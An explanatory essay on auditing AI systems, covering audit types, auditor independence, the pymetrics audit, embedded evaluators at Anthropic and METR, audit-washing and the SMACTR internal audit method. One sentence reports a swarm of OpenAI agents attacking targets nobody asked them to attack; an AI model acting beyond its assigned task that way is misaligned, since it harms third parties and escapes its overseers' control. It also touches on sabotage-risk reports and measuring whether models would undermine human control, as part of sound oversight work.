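# Why and how to audit AI systems: the arguments for auditing and the five steps from hypothesis to public report

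## What an AI audit is

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against a stated question or standard. It ends in a conclusion that others can rely on or contest. Journalists, academics, regulators, consultancies and developers' own staff carry out audits. They have examined hiring software, facial recognition, online advertising, the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending, and lately the general-purpose models behind chatbots. The practice dates from around 2010, and some lawmakers now require it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 statute that makes Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

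The definition has five parts: an auditor, an auditee, a question or standard, evidence, and a conclusion for someone else's use. *Auditing algorithms*, a 2022 paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, gives the example of a supermarket chain that uses facial recognition to judge whether customers are old enough to buy age-restricted goods. Suppose the chain hires a testing firm. The firm is the auditor, and the chain is the auditee, the party being examined. The question is whether the system misjudges age more often for some groups than for others. The evidence is the system's age judgments on a few thousand faces of known age, and the conclusion goes into a report for managers, customers or a regulator. The work can be useful testing without such a report, but it is an audit only if someone outside the engineering team receives a conclusion.

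Unlike a question, a standard is a requirement that the system either meets or fails. It may come from law, ethics, engineering practice or the auditee's own promises. The DRCF holds that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance, which is the degree of confidence that a conclusion entitles a reader to have. That seems too strong for factual questions. If a careful test finds that the cameras misjudge one group twice as often as another, people can rely on the finding before any regulator has decided how large a difference is acceptable. The DRCF is probably right about a question like "is this system safe?", because the answer depends on what counts as safe.

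Researchers disagree about what an AI audit is and what it is for. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The first definition could describe an investigation and the second an inspection of financial accounts, both of which are part of the history of the word "audit".

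### The tester and the accountant

In social science, an "audit study" is a kind of field experiment. Head and Metaxa's 2026 university lecture slides, *AI Auditing*, trace the method to the 1940s, when activists visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally. After Britain and the United States outlawed housing discrimination in the 1960s, teams of testers (for example, a white English person, a black English person and an immigrant) applied in person for the same housing, jobs or services, and researchers recorded who succeeded. Later researchers sent letters instead of people, including job applications that were identical except for the applicant's name. From the early 2010s they ran these studies online, and one found that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept a guest with a black-sounding name than one with a white-sounding name.

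A landlord who discriminates is unlikely to admit it or keep records of it. An audit study compares outcomes instead, so the researcher doesn't need the landlord's cooperation or records.

The method carried over to software with little change. In 2013 the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 racially associated names and looked at the ads Google placed beside the results. According to Head and Metaxa, ads hinting at an arrest record were 25% more likely to appear for black-sounding names. *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives two possible explanations. Google might have targeted the ads deliberately, or internet users might have been more likely to search for black names and then click on sites that mention arrests. Sweeney's test can't distinguish between them. Testing a system from outside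 can establish that a disparity exists, but finding the cause or a fix usually requires some access to how the system works internally.

Financial auditors start with the statements a company publishes about its own income and debts, and check them against the underlying records and accounting rules. They also examine internal controls, the procedures meant to catch the company's own errors and frauds. Auditors need the company's cooperation for all of this because the ledgers are private.

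Brundage and colleagues want to bring this model to frontier AI. Under their proposal, auditors would verify developers' claims about safety and security and judge their practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. One of their examples is a claim about how much computing power went into training a model. An auditor would have to compare the claimed figure with the company's logs, because questioning a chatbot can't confirm it. An auditor would likewise need minutes, approval emails and interviews to check a claim that senior staff reviewed a risk before release.

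Recent American law takes its idea of an AI audit from accounting. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 and AB 1405, two statutes signed in September 2026, both define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 includes a statement from the bill author's office that likens AI audits to the financial audits that reduce risk in capital markets.

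The two approaches can reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either auditor being wrong. The DRCF gives the example of software that moderates hate speech on a platform. What it calls a governance audit covers the platform's written policy, its definition of hate speech and its arrangements for human review. For an empirical audit, the auditor creates simulated users, has them post harmful, harmless and ambiguous material, and watches what the software does. A platform could have an excellent policy and software that doesn't enforce it, and only the empirical audit would catch that. The software might also do well on the test posts while nobody at the company is responsible for fixing its mistakes.

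The DRCF also describes a technical audit, in which experts examine the code, the training data and the goal that the developers trained the system to optimise. This is closer to software engineering than to testing or accounting. Birhane and colleagues mention other influences, including security testing and clinical trials. Dividing audits into two traditions is therefore a simplification, but it explains why people who agree that a system "needs an audit" may be picturing quite different work.

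### Benchmarks, red teams, impact assessments and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An auditor can use a benchmark score as evidence, but the score alone doesn't establish whether the model is good enough, for what use, or who should act on the result. Brundage and colleagues would call benchmarking "evaluation", their word for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and they reserve "audit" for something more demanding. Birhane and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of academic work. They exclude papers that study fairness or safety in the abstract, and papers about toy models that the researchers trained themselves, because no identified product or developer is held accountable for the result. They found 341 papers from 2018 to 2022 that met their criteria.

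In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find ways to make it fail. It resembles penetration testing, in which security specialists hunt for unexpected weaknesses and chain small ones together instead of working down a checklist. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one is only weak evidence that the system is sound, because the attackers may have lacked skill. Brundage and colleagues sensibly recommend adversarial testing as a core part of audits for misuse and security, but the auditor still has to judge what the successful attacks show about the question the audit set out to answer.

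Impact assessments are harder to separate from audits. An organisation typically writes one before it puts a system to use, setting out whom the system might harm and what the organisation plans to do about it. British data protection law, for example, requires organisations to send such an assessment to the regulator before they process personal data if the processing carries a high risk that they cannot reduce. Unlike an audit, which checks something that exists, the assessment is a forecast. The DRCF is inconsistent about how the two relate, listing impact assessment in one place as a method of governance audit and in another as something to use alongside audits for risks that tests can't cover. It is clearer to treat the assessment as the organisation's own statement, which an auditor may later compare with what happened.

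Certification may follow an audit, but only where a standard exists. An approved auditor certifies that a system meets the standard, and buyers or regulators then rely on the certificate without repeating the work. The DRCF adds that a certificate applies to particular uses of a system and can go out of date, because developers retrain many models on new data periodically, sometimes weekly or even daily.

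### Three hard cases

When a company releases a new model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's properties and risks and the tests the company ran. Parts of a system card may report an audit, because organisations can audit themselves. Birhane and colleagues accept an examination by a company's own employees if they are adequately separate from the team that built the system, or if the audit process is distinct from the engineering. But the card as a whole is closer to a company's financial accounts than to an auditor's opinion on them. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a report on the risk that its model might commit sabotage, and METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review, but not Anthropic's report, among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.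 The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also separates disclosure from auditing. A developer may put its required disclosures in a system card, but it must separately hire an auditor to check that it has complied.

Nearly the reverse case is a viral screenshot of a chatbot's appalling answer, posted by a user who is independent but hardly systematic. Head and Metaxa cite researchers who call this "everyday auditing", and it can matter a great deal. Twitter users noticed bias in how the site cropped photographs, and the company later published the code and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate harm. At a stretch, a screenshot even fits the definition that Birhane and colleagues give, since it has a target, an expectation and a wish to hold someone to account. But it doesn't show how many times the user tried, what else they typed, or how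 the system treats comparable requests. One bad output is good evidence that the system can produce one, but not of how often it does, so it's best to call the screenshot a lead. Fifty users would be auditing if they compared notes, tried the same requests and recorded every result, including the dull ones.

Calculating a single ratio can count as an audit, provided that someone other than the software's builders does it. Suppose employers must publish the impact ratio of their screening software, roughly as New York City's hiring law requires. This ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.50, or 0.6. The calculation qualifies as an audit because it answers a stated question about a named tool, a rejected applicant can use or dispute the result, and the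 result can be judged against a standard such as the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But it is an extremely narrow audit. Software that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1 on average and be useless to everyone. Financial auditors call the resulting problem the "expectations gap", in which the public takes an audit to guarantee far more than the auditor set out to check.

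### First, second and third parties

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. An organisation's own team does a first-party audit, a contractor does a second-party audit, and someone with no contract with the auditee does a third-party audit. Amazon's internal review of an experimental hiring algorithm was a first-party audit, and the company abandoned the algorithm after finding that it discriminated against women. The consultancy ORCAA did a second-party audit of the candidate-screening company HireVue. The news organisation ProPublica did a third-party audit of the reoffending scores sold by the company Northpointe, and showed that they falsely flagged black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants.

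People have disputed these labels. Pymetrics, another candidate-screening company, paid academics to audit its software and marketed the result as a "third-party audit". Members of the research community where the study appeared objected in an open letter because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. They were clearly right under the scheme above. But the paper that sets out the scheme also calls New York City's compulsory audits "third-party", although an employer may well pay for those.

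Writers on frontier AI mostly use "third party" in the looser sense. Brundage and colleagues use it for an independent outsider, even one paid by the auditee, though they consider that arrangement risky enough to need alternatives urgently. The Illinois act tells developers to "retain a third party". Developers may pay the third party, but the payment may not depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which officially designated verifiers may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" that do not depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls these "independent, third-party evaluations", and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) also uses the "third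 party" label. In SB 813's own definition of an AI auditor, however, the "third party" is the auditor's client. AB 1405, according to the digest published by CalMatters, bars auditors from an audit if their financial, business or employment ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

The 2022 scheme classes every auditor hired under the Illinois act as second-party. Birhane and colleagues go further and call any auditor with a contract "internal", including the "independent auditors" that large platforms must engage under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Ordinary usage is less confusing, because an internal audit is one an organisation does on itself and an external audit is one done by outsiders, whether hired or uninvited. Readers can't tell from either word who paid, who chose the questions, or who could block the report's publication. HireVue put its audit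 report behind a non-disclosure agreement, so a job applicant would have learned very little from the word "external".

An auditor with a contract usually gets more access to the system. An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, but cannot see its code, training data or weights (the numbers set during training). Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had only black-box access.

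An auditor who tests a system's behaviour, with or without a contract, typically follows five steps: forming a hypothesis, choosing the inputs, running the test, analysing the results and reporting them, ideally in public.

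## The case for auditing by outsiders

Most people who want outsiders to audit AI systems rely on some version of one argument, which has four premises:

1. Developers know things about their systems that the people affected cannot see.
2. Developers benefit from favourable findings about those systems.
3. Other people bear much of the harm when a system goes wrong.
4. An independent examiner with adequate access will find or confirm what developers' own reports would miss or withhold.

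The conclusion is that we should use such examiners. Brundage and colleagues argue this way about frontier AI, and the reasoning applies equally to hiring software. The last premise is the most doubtful because it assumes an examiner who is independent, competent and well informed, and most disputes about external audits are about whether anyone meets all three conditions.

Developers know more about their systems than anyone else does. A rejected job applicant sees one rejection and doesn't know how the software scored everybody else. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded this about his own company in a September 2026 essay quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

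Developers also have much to gain from favorable findings about their own systems. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that compete on capability and speed while deciding for themselves when a system is too risky to release. They also describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their work or approve a model early. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down.

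A company in that position can pick the more convenient of two accurate descriptions instead of lying. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which the evaluation group METR had read. The private version gave an estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But nobody outside the company could have known how close to two the estimate was without seeing the private version.

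Developers also suffer when their systems fail. They lose customers and face lawsuits, so their interests partly overlap with the public's. The overlap is smallest when nobody notices the failure. If hiring software wrongly rejects a good candidate, the candidate loses a job but the vendor usually loses nothing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly argues that scientists outside AI companies would suffer if humans lost control of AI, but have much less to gain than company employees from going faster.

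There is some evidence that outside examiners find problems. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then addressed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but contested part of its account, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. These cases show that outsiders can add something, but we can't use them to estimate how often outsiders miss problems, because problems that everyone misses go unreported.

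### Law, insurance and expertise

There are other reasons to want external audits, and some of them would hold even if every developer were perfectly honest.

Outside audits can make laws enforceable. A law that requires developers to follow their own safety plans achieves little if only the developers know whether they did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applies this argument to his proposal that companies slow down, and calls outside evaluators the key step in making any such commitment verifiable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests five principles for legislation, including testing and auditing as well as evaluators who work inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues add that, with private auditors, governments would not have to supply all the technical skill themselves.

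Buyers and insurers have their own reasons to want outside audits. Most hospitals and banks can't evaluate a frontier model, so Brundage and colleagues want them to share the results of one credible audit instead of each attempting its own. A buyer that relied on a recognised audit could also show a court that it had taken reasonable care. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly measured. Audits could supply the data they need to set premiums.

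Audits would help careful developers too. Suppose one company spends heavily on safety and a rival spends almost nothing but makes the same promises. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the rival can charge less and win the business. Economists call this adverse selection, and a credible audit counters it by giving the careful company a way to prove its claim. But an audit designed for buyers may not meet the public's needs. A bank wants to know whether a model makes mistakes with its accounts, and may care much less whether the model would help someone design a virus. Brundage and colleagues accept that informing buyers and protecting the public sometimes call for different audit designs.

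Outsiders also bring knowledge that the developer's staff lack. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Auditors who work with several developers can notice patterns that no single company would see, and can carry a good safeguard from one company to another. That benefit depends on wide participation. If only conscientious companies are audited, they bear an extra cost and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

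### Would publication be enough?

Making developers publish more would not be enough to remedy secrecy, though it would be simpler than auditing. Brundage and colleagues point out that some details should stay confidential and that many of the rest take an expert to interpret.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for safeguards. If a company published exactly how it stops a model from helping with chemical weapons, it would also tell attackers what they have to get around. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this reason and a commercial one, that information about computing power and training is sensitive. The commercial reason is weaker, since it protects the company more than the public. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because a training method that gives one company its lead could also help other companies build powerful models sooner.

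Readers of a published report can check whether it is consistent, but they can't compare it with logs and emails they don't have. Brundage and colleagues expect this limitation to matter more over time, partly because companies may use some of their most dangerous models only internally, where outsiders can't test them.

An auditor's verdict is still no substitute for published evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could assess the evaluators' judgment for themselves. Publication would also make it easier to identify evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they examine.

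### Who pays the auditor

Financial auditing is the standard example of how an auditor's independence can fail. Companies normally pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen, then one of the largest American accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts while also earning large consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry. They note that independent oversight of other technologies often began only after a major disaster.

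Some of the best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment that Esther Duflo and three other economists published in 2013, on environmental audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual rules, plants chose and paid their auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several rules at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone, but together the changes partly fixed the audits.

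AI companies have begun to borrow such ideas. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic has proposed that the law require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would prevent "evaluator shopping", where a company looks for the most lenient one. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that do other significant business with them. It would also bar any payment that depends on the findings.

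An evaluator can refuse fees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for an eleven-week assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Few other evaluators could do the same, and even an evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the company for access.

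### The pymetrics audit

The audit of pymetrics is unusually informative about payment and scope, because the auditors published their contract as well as their results. Job applicants play twelve short games adapted from psychological studies, and pymetrics' model recommends applicants who play like the employer's best current staff. The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every sex and racial group.

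In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University to check this promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, set out five questions:

1. Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly, to all seven groups that the American employment regulator lists?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could corrupted or deliberately biased training data produce an unfair model that passes the test?
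4. Do safeguards stop staff from releasing an unfair model by mistake or on purpose?
5. Does the company make assumptions when it prepares its data that could mislead the test?

The auditors had far more than black-box access. They read the source code and internal manuals, and received eight of the working files in which pymetrics' data scientists build models, including one with its full data. They worked on a virtual machine that pymetrics supplied, so that the company's code couldn't leak. At the end, they watched an employee build and release a model to check that the files matched what the company did in practice. They didn't tell pymetrics which tests they planned to run.

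To address worries about money, the contract had pymetrics pay the university in full, through a grant, before the company saw the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results, but first had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson's web page *Algorithm Audits* includes the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section redacted to protect technical details. It also includes Wilson's promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors.

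The auditors concluded that pymetrics did what it claimed. The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. To test for cheating, the auditors imagined a dishonest client who might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and then invent performance records for 50 people. However they rigged the training data, they couldn't get a biased model past the checks. They also found that the software didn't prevent a data scientist from releasing a model without running the fairness test. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

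The open letter described earlier objected that pymetrics had funded the audit and that its employees had co-authored the paper. Four of the eight authors worked for the company. According to the paper, these four contributed to the background, design and discussion, but did not write or change the audit's methods or results.

It was fair to object to the funding, but the limits on scope probably matter more. Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups it compared, and not to examine combinations such as black women. Leaving out combinations could hide a disparity. Suppose that 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the software passes 50 white women, 50 black men, 30 white men and 30 black women. Men and women both pass at 40%, and so do black and white applicants, so every ratio the auditors checked would be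 1. But black women pass at only 0.6 times the rate of white women.

The auditors also didn't examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They said that, as computer scientists, they weren't qualified to judge this, though a rejected applicant might well think it the most important question. Wilson and colleagues disclosed all these omissions, as well as their assumption that pymetrics was acting in good faith. The company itself selected the sample files, five of them at random. The audit is therefore good evidence that pymetrics hadn't made a mistake in its code, weaker evidence against deliberate deception, and no evidence that the software chose the right people.

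### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September 2026 essay proposes that auditors work much more closely with the companies they audit. He had become convinced that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. As a first step, he wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once, whatever other companies did.

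*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without its editorial control. According to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko), Anthropic could still redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

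Krywko asked two critics about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will become their friends and then find it hard to be critical. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

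This is a serious worry, and keeping auditors at a distance won't be enough to solve it. Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask can't get anything done. But the conversations auditors need also create friendships. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter suggests a partial remedy: a company could host several evaluation organisations and let them say where they disagree. Rotating the individual auditors would probably also help.

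METR, the first group to receive this kind of access at Anthropic, already had social ties to the industry. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest. The bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent also work alongside a bank's employees, but they represent the state, and the bank can't remove them.

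Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to withhold information has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, not technical. An early test came in November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

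Edwards's prediction looks right, since that is at least partly a commercial reason. Chiodo's verdict seems too harsh. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. It also published its disagreement about the early warning threshold on the same day. Readers learned what METR thought and how much they had to take on trust, but they could not check most of its reasoning.

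Companies that volunteer access can also give less than they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Even full access may change little if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions, as Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, still recommends starting now, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

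### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to gain credibility that a system or company hasn't earned. It can happen when an auditor correctly answers a small question, the company truthfully advertises that it passed an audit, and the public assumes the auditor looked at everything. pymetrics' marketing of its "third-party audit" carried this risk, however careful the auditors were. Gyges makes a stronger accusation about Amodei's plan, writing that presenting METR as a real check on Anthropic is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight.

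A hypothetical example shows how much damage a lax audit can do. Suppose that half the systems on a market are unsafe. A strict audit passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones, so about 83% of the systems that pass are safe. A lax audit also passes 95% of the safe systems, but it passes 80% of the unsafe ones, so only about 54% of the systems that pass are safe, barely more than the 50% with no audit. If buyers see only the word "audited", they may be 83% confident that a system is safe when they should be only 54% confident. The makers of unsafe systems also have an incentive to choose the lax auditor.

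This objection applies only to weak audits. But a bad audit can be worse than none, because it may reassure people who would otherwise have been cautious. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want every audit to state its scope and how much confidence it justifies. This should help people who read the report more than those who see only the advertisement.

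### Auditing before there are standards

Another objection is that audits of frontier AI are premature. Financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to apply, but Krywko notes that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Cotra worries that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about the risk are too general to confirm or refute. Certifying such a claim would make it seem more precise than it is.

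Cotra thinks outsiders should investigate now, the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses about risk, finding creative ways to test them and publishing the evidence. Companies and outside researchers could then use that evidence to develop standards. Apollo Research prefers to start with developers' own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or falsify. The two approaches can work together, but Cotra's seems the better place to start while those claims remain so vague, because an auditor who checks only a company's claims will miss anything the company leaves out.

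Auditors don't need a standard to make factual findings, like the one about the supermarket's cameras. For example, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Having a standard doesn't settle everything. The four-fifths rule let pymetrics' auditors reach a clear verdict, but they had promised not to ask whether it was the right rule.

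## The case for auditing by the developer itself

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) argue in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that developers should audit their own systems before release, using the ethical principles they have publicly adopted as the standard. They point out that outsiders tend to examine a system after its release, when it may already have harmed people. Employees can examine it earlier, while the company can still fix or abandon it. Employees can also see the training data, the unfinished versions of a model and the decisions behind them, while most outsiders see only outputs.

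The claims about timing and access describe common practice, but exceptions are possible, as the government institutes' pre-release tests and the pymetrics audit showed. The claim about acting before launch is the strongest part of the argument. Amazon's decision to abandon its hiring algorithm supports it, though a company that can act early may still choose not to.

Developers already test their products, but an audit looks for harm that ordinary quality checks can miss. Raji and colleagues compare AI to a power plant that produces electricity reliably while polluting the area around it. Quality checks would show that the plant works, but finding the pollution would take a separate check. The researchers call the audit process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike AI development, which is usually fast.

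### Auditing a photo booth in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* describes an audit procedure called SMACTR, named for its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The artifacts are mostly documents. The procedure borrows heavily from aviation and medical devices, where manufacturers keep records that an inspector can follow. To illustrate it, Raji and colleagues invent a consultancy that has adopted five principles, including fairness and privacy, and a client that wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

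In the scoping stage, the product team gives the auditors a description of what the booth should do and a statement of the principles it should satisfy. The auditors, who hardly touch the software at this stage, write an ethical review of who the booth might affect and how, and a social impact assessment of how serious the harm could be. For the booth, the worst likely outcome is an excluded or disappointed customer. For a second invented client, which wants software to screen for child abuse, a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could end in a child's death.

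SMACTR begins after the auditors' employer has decided to audit a product, and Raji and colleagues leave open how to choose which products need auditing. This choice is important because a company could audit its photo booths thoroughly and never audit its child abuse screening software. Raji and colleagues note that in finance, the head of internal audit decides how the auditors work and how much evidence they need. An AI company could also let its head of audit choose which systems to audit.

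To find out who built what in the mapping step, the auditors list the people involved, map the development process and write an overview of the engineering, then review existing design records and interview the engineers. The interviews matter because decisions that made sense individually can combine badly. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method for listing the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For the booth, the list includes failures with customers whose expressions differ from those the software is designed to detect, such as some autistic people and people from cultures with different customs about smiling.

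Next, the auditors use a checklist to collect the documents that the engineers should have written. One is the model card, which describes how the engineers built a model, what they intend it for and how it performs for different groups. Another is the datasheet, which describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. If a document is missing, the auditors may make the team write it, or write it themselves. The booth's software was trained on photographs in which about 78% of the people were 45 or younger. An outsider might discover by experiment that the booth misses older people's smiles, but auditors who read the datasheet can suspect the problem and its cause before anyone runs a test.

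In the testing stage, the auditors try to make the booth fail, starting with the failures they listed earlier. They record the results and rate each risk high, mid or low in a risk chart, according to its likelihood and severity. Suppose they photograph 200 smiling people aged 45 or under and 200 older people, and the booth misses 10 smiles in the younger group (5%) and 30 in the older group (15%). Does this difference violate the principle of fairness?

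The principle doesn't contain a number, so nobody can tell whether the booth meets it. Raji and colleagues recognise that engineers will want to know how close to equal is close enough, but suggest only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Critics had already complained that AI principles were too vague to hold anyone to account, and an audit achieves little if no result could violate the principle. The best remedy is to choose the threshold during scoping, before anyone has seen the results. If the consultancy had promised that no age group's miss rate would exceed another's by more than five percentage points, the booth would fail. A company could still choose a lax threshold, but outsiders could then criticise it, as they can criticise the four-fifths rule that pymetrics promised to meet.

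In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles and update their analysis of the risks. Together with the engineers, they write a plan for reducing those risks. For the booth, the plan might be to retrain the software on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. The consultancy could then approve the product. It might never approve the child abuse software, because the team might be unable to make it safe enough. Finally, the auditors put all the documents into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and summarise them in a report. The file should let a later reader reconstruct the key decisions.

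### When the auditor's employer disagrees

Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and that their audits could become reputation management. The employer sets the auditors' budget, decides who may read their report, and can launch the product despite a damning report.

A separate reporting line would help protect internal auditors. If the head of audit answers to the executive in charge of the photo booths, a critical report could damage the auditor's career. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving someone, such as a head of internal audit, the job of telling the board or its supervisory arm whether the company's processes for managing severe risks are adequate. This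 protects auditors from product managers, but not from a board that is keen to launch.

The power to overrule is harder to deal with. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board can reverse the leaders' decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to stop the leaders from overriding the group. That would strengthen the group, but the group would then be deciding whether to release a model instead of checking someone else's decision, so somebody else would need to audit it.

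It may be better to leave the decision with executives but require them to sign for it. An executive could still release the photo booth with a 15% miss rate for older customers, but would have to acknowledge the finding, accept the risk and give a reason in writing. Executives are less tempted to overrule an auditor when a regulator or court may later read their explanation. However, staff who expect lawyers to read their reports may write more guardedly.

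Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve each report on the risks of the company's models. They must then send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report. Because the officer both approves decisions about models and receives complaints that the company has broken the policy, staff can complain to another executive instead. A complaint about the officer must also reach a member of the board.

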